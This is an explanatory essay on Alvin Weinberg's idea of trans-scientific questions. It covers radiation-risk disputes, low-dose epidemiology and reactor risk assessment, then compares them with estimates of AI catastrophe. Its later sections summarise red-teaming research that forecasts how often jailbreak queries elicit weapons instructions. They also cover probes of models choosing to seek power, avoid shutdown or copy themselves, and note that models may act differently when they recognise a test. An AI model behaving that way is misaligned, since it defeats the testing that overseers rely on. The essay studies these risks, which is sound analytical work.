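# Trans-Scientific Questions and the Limits of Scientific Authority on AI Catastrophe

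## What Weinberg meant by a trans-scientific question

A trans-scientific question is a question of fact that scientists can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer, either in practice or in principle. The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1915–2006) introduced the term in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), an essay for the journal *Minerva*. His main examples, both from nuclear power, were how much harm very small doses of radiation do and how likely a catastrophic reactor accident is. Both questions have true answers, but governments had to license reactors without knowing them. Governments now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI). Some scientists think it could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, while others of equal standing think the chance is negligible. Weinberg used the term in more than one sense, and whether the question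 about AI is trans-scientific depends on which sense is meant.

### The disputes behind the essay

Weinberg had spent his working life on reactors. In *Preface*, the introduction to a journal issue in Weinberg's honour, Spiewak recounts that Weinberg joined the Manhattan Project's reactor designers just after Pearl Harbor and later shared the patent on the first light-water reactor, the type that most nuclear power stations now use. From 1955 to 1973 he directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Weinberg supported the technology but called it a "Faustian bargain", in which society gains an inexhaustible source of energy and in return has to keep its institutions stable.

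By 1972 the AEC was losing the public's trust, in large part because of two scientists whose laboratory it funded. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, worked at the Livermore laboratory in California. In October 1969 they told a symposium in San Francisco that if every American received the permissible dose of radiation throughout life, 0.17 rad a year, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. *Fallout over Radiation* gives this estimate. It is a chapter of a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, by Garrison, Morton and Norman, gives the figure in the published paper as at least 16,000. For comparison, people in most parts of the world receive between 0.05 and 0.20 rad a year from natural sources.

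Calabrese (2023) reconstructs the arithmetic in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. A dose of 0.17 rem a year from birth to age thirty adds up to about 5 rem (for this kind of radiation, a rem and a rad are equivalent). Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 5 rem raise it by 5 percent. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans already developed cancer each year. A 5 percent increase adds 14 cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among some 100 million people over thirty. Gofman and Tamplin added 2,000 more because children are more sensitive to radiation.

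Anyone can check every part of this sum except the 1 percent per rem. The human data came from people who had received doses of around 100 rads, and Gofman and Tamplin extrapolated in a straight line down to a twentieth of that dose, spread over thirty years. The AEC's staff replied that a dose probably does less harm when it arrives slowly, and that the whole population could never receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. One commissioner estimated that all the plants then running, under construction or planned would together cause less than one case a year.

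The two sides' estimates differed partly because the 17,000 was calculated for everyone receiving the legal limit, and the commissioner's figure for what the plants would really release. But they also disagreed about what a small dose does to a human body, and neither side had a measurement of that. The journal *Science* reported in February 1970 that nobody could prove or disprove most of Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions, though most of their peers thought at least some of them were wrong. Gofman himself had told a conference in 1964 that getting enough data would require surveying one to twenty million people over at least ten years. Despite this uncertainty, Gofman and Tamplin nearly doubled their estimate, to 32,000, and Gofman said that AEC officials did not have "a shred of honesty". Calabrese, who regards the straight-line assumption as unproven, accuses the pair of adjusting their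 inputs to reach the higher total. He also notes that expert committees a decade later, which still used a straight line, put the risk about ten times lower.

Weinberg thought both camps were wrong not to admit that science could not resolve the question. His verdict is somewhat suspect because he headed an AEC laboratory, and an unknowable cancer toll frightens people less than a toll of 17,000. But his view was no comfort to the AEC, because he wrote in the same essay that no finite experiment can ever prove an environmental factor harmless.

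Weinberg judged a second dispute differently. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested the emergency cooling meant to keep a reactor core from melting if the normal cooling fails. According to the NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the system, without reaching the core. The test core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Experts fought over whether they could learn anything about a real plant from so small a model, and newspapers covered the dispute. Weinberg still classed the question as scientific because further experiments and analysis could settle it, so even bitter disagreement among experts is not enough to make a question trans-scientific.

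### The definition and its three senses

Weinberg briefly defined trans-scientific questions as questions which "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". His fuller definition specifies that they are questions of fact, which scientists can phrase in their own terms but cannot answer.

Two of Weinberg's examples show how similar a scientific question and a trans-scientific one can be. Every expert agrees that a catastrophe would follow if all the safety rods in a boiling-water reactor failed at the moment the turbine shut down and nothing else intervened. But qualified experts disagree about whether all the rods can ever fail at once. They all think it extremely improbable, but some call it incredible and others refuse to, and Weinberg held that nobody can show which of them is right.

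He then separated three senses in which questions go beyond science. In the plainest, answering the question would be too expensive. For example, detecting the genetic effect of a radiation dose near the legal limit would take billions of mice. No law of nature forbids such an experiment, but nobody will ever run it. Weinberg also included the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident in this group.

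In the second sense, a question is trans-scientific because of its subject matter. Physicists can predict how a collection of hydrogen atoms will behave because the atoms are identical, but people differ from one another and are conscious. Social scientists can sometimes predict what a large group will do on average, but policy often depends on what one person will do. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do. Weinberg thought this limit came from what social scientists study, not from the youth of their field, and that computers would not remove it, although they had saved social scientists a great deal of labour.

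The third sense concerns value. Weinberg's cases were disputes inside science, such as whether pure research deserves more money than applied research, but the point also applies to public decisions. One of his examples was the supersonic airliner that the United States had considered building. In his view, scientists had settled that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, while the effect of the engine exhaust on the ozone layer was a partly scientific and partly trans-scientific question. Whether to build the aircraft, given its cost and what else the money could buy, depended mainly on what people value.

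This last sense fits poorly with the definition, which covers questions of fact. Weinberg himself wrote that value questions concern what is valuable, not what is true. He seems to have wanted one word for all the questions scientists are asked but cannot settle as scientists. As a result, "trans-scientific" can mean either that a question has a factual answer that science cannot reach, or that it has no factual answer.

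Harvey Brooks, a physicist at Harvard, found a different ambiguity. In a letter to *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, he called the distinction useful but complained that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. This matters in practice because a government that lacks only better instruments can pay for them and perhaps put off its decision, but it gains nothing by waiting if no amount of research will produce an answer.

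### Engineering without a prototype

Weinberg also counted engineering as partly trans-scientific, above all in fields that are developing fast, and he took most of the essay's examples from it. Engineers work to deadlines and budgets, so they have to make decisions with incomplete data. They make up for the missing data with "engineering judgement", which mostly means caution. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will deform under load makes the part thicker than it probably needs to be. Overdesign costs money, so engineers have a reason to collect more data, but at some point they stop collecting it and build.

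The only way to remove the remaining uncertainty is to test a full-size prototype under the exact conditions it will meet in service. Jet engine makers do this, but nobody can do it for the Aswan Dam, a very large bridge or a 1,000-megawatt breeder reactor, so builders have to extrapolate from smaller or older cases, as the engineers in Idaho did with their nine-inch core. Such structures may also serve for a hundred years, so even if someone did build a prototype, there would be little sense in waiting for its weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one. Weinberg concluded that every advancing technology carries some uncertainty that nobody can fully resolve, "as a matter of principle".

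Calling a question unanswerable "in principle" may be too strong for the dam, where the obstacle is mostly money. The description fits better when the obstacle is time. If a prototype takes decades to show its faults, engineers in a fast-moving field will have moved on to other designs by then, and its record will no longer apply to what they build. In a slow-moving field, the record can still be useful because the designs have changed less.

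Engineers can also shift a question back towards science. While the dispute over radiation continued, designers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, and in June 1971 the AEC proposed to tighten its guidelines by about that factor. Nobody had found out what the old dose did, but the answer mattered less because the new dose was so much closer to zero, where all scientists agree that there is no danger.

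### The restatement of 1985

Thirteen years later, in *Science and Its Limits* (1985), Weinberg drew the boundary between scientific and trans-scientific questions differently. He began with regulators, who must by law set limits on hazards that scientists cannot measure. He argued that science deals with regularities, so it is not surprising that it loses its power to predict when events are rare and unique.

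Weinberg distinguished two kinds of rare event. The first is accidents, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 or the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. People understand the causes of these well enough but cannot say with confidence how likely they were beforehand. The second is harm from very low exposures to radiation or chemicals, where the causal link is uncertain. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the cause of the injury is clear and a court only has to decide who was at fault, but if someone blames an illness on lead from the car's exhaust, the court has to decide whether the lead caused it at all.

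In both cases scientists fall back on probabilities, and Weinberg drew the new boundary according to how well those probabilities are known. Science covers events that are certain to follow from their causes and events whose probability can be stated precisely. Trans-science covers "events whose probability of occurrence is itself highly uncertain". An event can therefore be random and still fall within science. No physicist can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but quantum mechanics gives a probability that is not in doubt. An engineer's estimate that the yearly chance of a meltdown is one in 20,000 falls under trans-science because it may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

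Weinberg's 1972 definition classifies questions by whether science can answer them, whereas his 1985 version classifies events by how firmly anyone knows their probability. The later definition therefore excludes questions of value. It includes human behaviour only when nobody can reliably estimate its probability, which is true of a leader in a crisis but not of a million motorists. It also makes some questions of fact awkward to express. For example, whether a dose of radiation can be too small to do any harm is a question about how bodies work, and one has to recast it as a question about somebody's chance of cancer before the later definition applies.

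The new line between science and trans-science is also a matter of degree (Weinberg called it "somewhat fuzzy"), and it moves. Engineers learn a little more about how likely meltdowns are from each year that reactors run without one, so a question can start out trans-scientific and later stop being so. Spiewak's definition is even looser. It covers questions that science cannot answer precisely enough for the people who have to decide, so a tenfold uncertainty might be harmless for one decision and a serious problem for another.

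### Frequency, calculated probability and credence

If trans-science is about uncertain probabilities, it matters which kind of probability is meant. People use percentages to mean at least three different things.

A frequency comes from counting past events. If a commuter's train ran late on 20 of the last 200 working days, it ran late 10 percent of the time, and that rate will hold as long as the coming months resemble the past ones. Weinberg's own example was road deaths, which forecasters can predict very well for the following year because there are so many.

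The probability of an event can be calculated even if the event has never been observed. Suppose the commuter sets two alarm clocks, and each fails on one morning in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both clocks will fail on one morning in 10,000, since 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. She can work this out without ever having overslept, but the calculation depends on her knowing what can go wrong. The answer is wrong if both clocks run off the mains and a power cut can stop them together, and it leaves out the mornings when the alarms ring and she sleeps through them.

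A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The commuter is 80 percent sure that her sister will accept a job in another city. She has no identical cases to count and no mechanism to calculate from, so she bases the number on what she knows about her sister. Their mother may say 40 percent without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake. Her sister's answer will not show whether 80 percent was right, but if the commuter had recorded hundreds of credences, one could check whether about eight in ten of the things she called 80 percent likely came true.

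In practice, these kinds of probability mix. Analysts usually calculate a probability from frequencies, one for each part, and where a part has no record, they use a credence instead. The result is then no more reliable than that guess. Weinberg acknowledged this about reactors, writing that until enough operating experience has accumulated, "one is left with rather subjective judgments".

### What the AI figures refer to

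The published figures for AI risk also refer to different events. Human extinction means nobody is left alive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An AI catastrophe is harm from AI to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers, with extinction as the extreme case. If someone used an AI system to design a virus that killed a third of the world's population, and the rest rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. So over any given period, extinction through AI cannot be more probable than an existential catastrophe through AI, which cannot be more probable than an AI catastrophe.

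Public debate blurs the distinctions between catastrophe, extinction and loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in 2023 that AI had about a 10 percent chance of bringing catastrophic consequences for humanity. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), published in October by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed an interview in which Hinton put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20 percent. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke that month of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such a loss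 of control may or may not end in extinction, and Christiano gave no probability for it.

Researchers' estimates differ widely even when they mean the same event. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Hinton, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01 percent. Hinton's lower figure, 10 percent, is more than a thousand times as high.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that Hinton's number is not based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist does not make it scientific. Hinton answered that he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and that he was not making a prediction. He had already partly conceded the point on the BBC's *Newsnight*. As 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reported, he called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate but also said that nobody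 knows how to make a reasonable one. He still dismissed 1 percent as foolish, so he evidently believes that some numbers can be ruled out even if nobody knows how to calculate the right one.

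## Harms too rare to measure by experiment

Weinberg's figure of billions of mice comes from a short calculation. Similar arithmetic limits what epidemiologists can learn from studying nuclear workers and what developers can learn from testing an AI system.

### Eight billion mice

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, or roughly 30 rems, double the mutation rate in mice. Weinberg rounded the legal limit of 0.17 rem a year down to 150 millirems (0.15 rem), which is 0.5 percent of 30 rems. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate by 0.5 percent. He wrote that detecting this increase would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent.

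He did not show his working, so what follows is a reconstruction. Split N mice into two equal groups, expose one group, and count the new mutations in each. Let μ be the average number of mutations per unexposed animal and δ the fractional increase that the radiation causes. The exposed group should then show about δμN/2 more mutations than the other. But the two counts would also differ by chance. For rare, independent events the variance of a count equals its average, so the variance of the difference is about μN, and a typical chance difference is the square root of that. The experimenter wants the real excess to be z times as large as the typical chance difference, where z depends on the confidence level:

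δμN/2 = z√(μN), and therefore N = 4z²/(δ²μ)

Here δ is 0.005 and μ is 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one mutation in 18,500 animals. At 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645 if the experimenter is looking only for an increase, and N is 8.0 billion animals. At 60 percent confidence, z is 0.253 and N is 190 million.

The weak point is the baseline rate, μ, which Weinberg did not give. The value 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was picked to reproduce his first figure, so matching that figure is not evidence for the formula. The second figure is better evidence, because the ratio between the two does not depend on μ. The formula gives a ratio of 42, and his figures give 41. If he had tested for decreases as well as increases, the ratio would have been between 5 and 6. He therefore very probably did a calculation like this one.

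Neither confidence level is strict. At 60 percent, a harmless dose would look harmful in four experiments out of ten. Even with 8 billion mice, the expected excess would barely reach the threshold for statistical significance, so the experimenter would miss a real effect of 0.5 percent half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 18 billion mice.

The experiment needs so many mice mainly because of the δ² in the formula. The number of mice grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many. A higher dose has a larger effect and therefore needs fewer mice. In a footnote, Weinberg considered giving the mice 5 rem, roughly what a woman might receive during her child-bearing years, and put the number needed at about 10 million. The formula gives 7 million. Such an experiment is conceivable, but it has to assume that 5 rem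 at once does the same damage as 5 rem spread over decades. Weinberg added that there are serious difficulties in extrapolating from mice to people.

### The straight line

The alternative to counting is to measure the effect of a high dose and use it to calculate the effect of a low one. Radiation regulators do this with the linear no-threshold model. "Linear" means that the risk of cancer or of an inherited mutation rises in proportion to the dose, and "no threshold" means that even the smallest dose adds some risk. Gofman and Tamplin used a straight line of this kind to calculate their 17,000 cancers, and Weinberg used one to calculate his 0.5 percent.

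The evidence for the line came from large doses. The American geneticist Hermann Muller gave fruit flies heavy doses of X-rays in 1926 and 1927 and found mutations in their offspring. In his Nobel lecture twenty years later, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose". Undark's *Of Science, Fear, and Nuclear Radiation* recounts how committees of the US National Academy of Sciences then extended the model from mutations to cancer, using early data on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

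The International Commission on Radiological Protection, in a passage quoted by the NRC, describes the risk from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) among those survivors as proportional to dose down to about 10 rads. Below that, it says, ordinary variation in the cancer rate and small biases in the data increasingly hide any effect. Any estimate of the risk from a smaller dose therefore depends on an assumption about how risk changes with dose. Cells may repair slow damage better than sudden damage, in which case risk should rise less steeply at low doses. Many experts reduce the slope for this reason, but the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement. There may also be a threshold dose below which radiation has no effect. Some scientists think that small doses are good for people because they stimulate the body's defences, an idea called hormesis.

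About 20 percent of Americans already die of a solid cancer, which makes it hard to choose between these shapes by counting cancers. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports that the current limit for the public is 100 millirems a year above background, and that the NRC calculates that receiving that much every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. The reasoning used for the mice implies a study of about 140,000 people, half of them exposed, all followed until death. The study would be very long but not absurdly large. It would need far fewer subjects than the mouse experiment, mainly because cancer deaths are much more common than new mutations.

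But a single year at the limit gives only about a seventieth of the lifetime dose, so the study would have to be 4,900 times as large, or about 700 million people. Both figures also assume that the two groups are otherwise alike. That is hard to ensure because people aren't randomly assigned to a lifetime of radiation, and if the exposed group smoked slightly more, that alone could account for an extra 0.35 percentage points.

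### What the nuclear workers added

Nuclear workers are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because they receive small doses over many years and wear dosimeters that record them. INWORKS, a joint French, British and American study, linked the dose records of 308,297 workers to death registers. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*, a review of environmental causes of cancer, reports that the workers' death rate from solid cancers rose by 47 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 79 percent. A gray is 100 rads, a very large dose. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* explains that scientists call anything under a tenth of a gray a low dose, and that most nuclear workers stay in that range over a whole career. For a worker with a career total of 10 rads, 47 percent per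 gray means an increase of just under 5 percent.

A British study gave a lower but compatible figure. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, analysed 167,003 workers whom the national registry had followed for an average of 32 years. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28 percent per sievert (100 rem), with an interval of 6 to 53 percent. The upward trend remained when they excluded doses above 10 rem, so it did not depend only on the most heavily exposed workers. Both studies include British workers, so they are not fully independent.

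These results can be compared with the one number in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation that nobody could check, the 1 percent per rem. The INWORKS estimate is about 0.5 percent, and the British registry's is about 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough, because Gofman and Tamplin were counting new cases in a whole population, including children, while the workers were adults. But it suggests that their figure was two to four times too high, which is closer than many of their opponents would have expected.

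The linear model still has critics. Carol Marcus, a nuclear medicine physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who petitioned the NRC in 2015 to abandon it, wrote that it "is based on hogwash". The critics' main argument is biological. Cells constantly suffer mutations, mostly from oxygen, and usually repair them or destroy themselves. Jeffry Siegel, Charles Pennington and Bill Sacks argued in 2017 that low doses stimulate these defences while high doses overwhelm them, so one cannot infer the effect of low doses from that of high doses. The Health Physics Society, an organisation of radiation safety experts, takes the milder position, according to Undark, that studies have demonstrated harm only above 5 to 10 rem delivered at high rates, and that estimates of harm below this are speculative and should allow for an effect of zero.

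The argument from repair is strong against the bomb data because the survivors received their dose almost instantly. It is weaker against the worker studies, since the workers received theirs slowly and their cells had time to make repairs. Confounding is a better objection to those studies. Smoking could produce an increase of a few percent if the more exposed workers also smoked more, but one would then expect a noticeably larger increase for lung cancer than for other cancers. In INWORKS the increase for lung cancer was 56 percent per gray, only a little above the figure for all solid cancers. The interval ran from 8 to 102 percent, however, so this is only weak evidence against confounding by smoking.

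The evidence for hormesis has the same weakness to a greater degree. Some studies found less cancer where natural background radiation is high, but *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* acknowledges that such places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner. The same review describes Misasa, a Japanese spa town known for its radon, where residents had unusually low cancer mortality. When researchers later compared residents by the radon level in their houses, the difference disappeared.

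Expert bodies have mostly kept the linear no-threshold model, partly out of caution. In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed more than two dozen recent studies and concluded that they supported continued use of the model. Two of its scientists, John Boice and Roy Shore, told Undark that relying on a threshold would be prudent only if virtually all the data showed no excess risk at low doses. This argument is about which mistake would be worse, and it doesn't settle whether a threshold exists. Critics think overestimating the risk is the worse mistake, and cite the people who died as a result of the evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

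### The American rules in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model, which the order described as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the physics news service AIP. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would be necessary.

The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule that keeps the straight-line model. The agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer, and cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. It also found that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model" was available. The dose limits would stay at 100 millirems a year for the public and 5,000 for workers.

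The agency does want to drop the rule, known as ALARA, that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the limits. The NRC argues that operators and inspectors had stopped considering what was reasonable and pushed doses down regardless of cost, at levels where the margin of error includes zero harm. Under the proposal, an operator would not have to act on a public dose below 25 millirems a year. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that actual doses are now well below that and may not stay there without pressure to keep them low. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied lowering the standard. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he said, as quoted in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*.

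The NRC's proposed rule would still assume that very small doses do some harm, but would stop requiring operators to do much to prevent it. The comment period closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for February 17, 2027. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

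### Unanswerable, or only slow?

For cancer, much of the question could be answered, given enough time. Scientists can now detect an effect among people whose career total was under 10 rads, a tenth of the doses on which the 1970 estimates were based. Epidemiologists detected it with about 300,000 people, rather than the million or more that Gofman had expected, because they followed them for decades. This supports Brooks's complaint that Weinberg did not distinguish questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet.

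But the number of people needed still grows with the inverse square of the dose. Detecting the effect of 1 rem instead of 10 takes about a hundred times as many people, and there are not 30 million nuclear workers to study. For one year's dose at the legal limit, direct counting is as hopeless as Weinberg said, and any further progress will have to come from learning how cells respond to damage. There has been least progress on Weinberg's own example, inherited mutations. Researchers have not detected these even in the children of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, who received far more than 150 millirems.

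### What a clean test record shows about an AI system

An AI developer who wants to know how often a system does something dangerous has an easier problem in one respect. Suppose a failure is unmistakable when it happens, and the developer runs n independent tests without seeing one. If the chance of failure on each test is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5 percent. If p were any higher, n tests would produce no failures less than 5 percent of the time.

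Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

If a system completes a million test runs without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than three times in a million. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day.

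| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 1.1 trillion | 1 in 365 billion | about one a year |

The top row is the realistic one, because test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a test that finds no failures cannot establish that, for the same reason that no finite experiment can prove a dose harmless.

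Still, the required sample grows much more slowly under 3/n than under the inverse square. To rule out a failure rate a tenth as high, the developer needs ten times as many runs, while the mouse experimenter needs a hundred times as many mice to detect an effect a tenth as large. This is because mice also mutate without radiation. If they never did, a single mutant would prove the effect, and 11 million exposed mice would very probably produce one. The developer loses this advantage when the harm also happens without AI. Someone who asks whether chatbots have increased the number of poisonings has to detect the extra cases among the ordinary ones, so the required sample again follows the inverse square.

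The rule also requires the tests to resemble real use, which is hard to achieve. Strictly, each run must be an independent random draw from the situations the system will face. A million runs made from the same thousand prompts are closer to a thousand tests than to a million. Real users do things that testers did not think of, and some try to make the system fail. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. And if a failure can happen only when the system controls something important, runs in which it controls nothing important do not count towards n.

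### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test by measuring each query's "elicitation probability," the probability that it produces the forbidden output, instead of marking the query as a pass or a fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, so two queries that both pass can have very different elicitation probabilities. The highest probabilities in the test give some indication of how much higher those of rarer queries will be.

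The researchers first converted each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest score among n queries should, under fairly general conditions, rise linearly with the logarithm of n. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 adds as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers therefore fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

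To check the line, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making it. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time across all settings, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time.

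They also estimated the chance that at least one of many queries succeeds, and found that it can be high even when each query is unlikely to work. For example, if 100,000 people each try something with a one in 100,000 chance of success, multiplying their chances of failure shows that there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

Another experiment is closer to the worries about loss of control. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model for its own application) and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. For cases in which no prompt in the test sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, they forecast how often prompts in the larger set would. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with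 more than 10,000 for forecasts using the bell curve. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

This is the same kind of reasoning as the linear no-threshold model. In both cases, researchers measure what they can, assume the trend continues in a straight line, and use that line to estimate what they can't measure. The AI researchers had the advantage of being able to generate a larger set of queries and see whether the line held. But none of their larger sets exceeded 500,000 queries, and a system with a billion uses a day handles 2,000 times that many. They think the line would hold that far, and it may well, but they lacked the resources to check. As they recommend, a developer can at least keep measuring after release and notice if the worst queries are getting worse faster than forecast.

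The larger limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source. They acknowledge that they studied only a change in the number of queries, and that real adversaries adapt to the model and real users put it to new uses. Testing more queries would make the forecast for that source more accurate, but it would provide very little information about queries the source would never produce.

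## Calculating the probability of an accident that has not happened

In the early 1970s reactor engineers had very few accidents to extrapolate from, but they had plenty of records of valves that stuck and pumps that failed to start. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such records to estimate the probability of a disaster. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could cause the accident, estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add the results. Aerospace engineers had long used this approach, but according to *Science and Its Limits* it first became prominent in 1975, when the NRC published a study of reactor safety led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

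### A small event tree

Analysts usually draw the sequences as an event tree, which starts from one failure and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For example, a reactor might lose its outside electricity supply once in 50 years. Control rods should then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. Either of two backup diesel generators can run the pumps. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the water boils away and the fuel melts.

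Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the rods fail to drop one time in 100,000, that each generator fails one time in 100, and that the crew runs out of time one time in four.

| After the outside power fails | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Core melts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods drop, a generator starts | almost all cases | about 1 in 50 | No |
| Rods drop, both generators fail, crew restores power | 0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.75 | 15 in 10 million | No |
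| Rods drop, both generators fail, crew is too late | 0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.25 | 5 in 10 million | Yes |
| Rods do not drop | 0.02 × 0.00001 | 2 in 10 million | Yes |

The two sequences that end in a melt have a combined probability of 7 in 10 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), or one melt in about 1.4 million reactor-years. The analyst then draws a tree for each of the other starting events, such as a burst pipe or a fire, and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end badly. If nobody has counted how often a generator fails, the analyst can estimate the rate with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to everything that could cause it.

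A melt need not harm the public, because the containment building may hold. A full assessment therefore also estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people. The worst accident in Rasmussen's study had a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. It would cause 3,300 early deaths, 45,000 early illnesses and 1,500 cancers a year among 10 million people. Almost all of those cancers would come from doses below 1,000 millirems a year, so the estimate involved both of Weinberg's main trans-scientific questions. He suggested that analysts count health effects only among the heavily exposed, and report the total dose for everyone else without converting it into cancers.

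### Failures that share a cause

The tree multiplied 1/100 by 1/100 because it treated the generators as independent. If 5 percent of each generator's failures instead come from something that stops both, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, that shared cause stops both 5 times in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.05). Both fail independently another 0.9 times in 10,000 (0.0095 × 0.0095). The total is 5.9 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the tree. The frequency of a melt more than quadruples, to about 32 in 10 million, although each generator is as reliable as before.

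Adding a third generator cuts the chance of losing all the generators by only about 15 percent if the shared cause stops all three, compared with a factor of 100 if failures were independent.

Analysts know this and put shared causes into their models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) explains that they usually do so with a single estimate of the fraction of failures that are shared. But it also describes how the models treat each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, one earthquake caused a series of failures at several reactors at once. It cut the outside power lines and set off a tsunami that flooded nearly all the emergency generators.

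Analysts often estimate the frequency of an accident by multiplying the frequency of an initiating failure by the fraction of time the safety systems are out of order. This is correct only if the systems are no more likely to be out of order when the failure occurs than at any other time, but a storm that brings down power lines can also damage a backup generator. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the assumptions needed to give a reactor one constant frequency of core damage are typically unrealistic, and that it is hard to say how good an approximation the result is.

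### Too small to check, and never known to be complete

Weinberg had two objections that better data on generators would not have resolved. One was that the calculated probability is too small to check. In his 1972 essay, he remarked that measuring such a failure rate directly would mean building about a thousand reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

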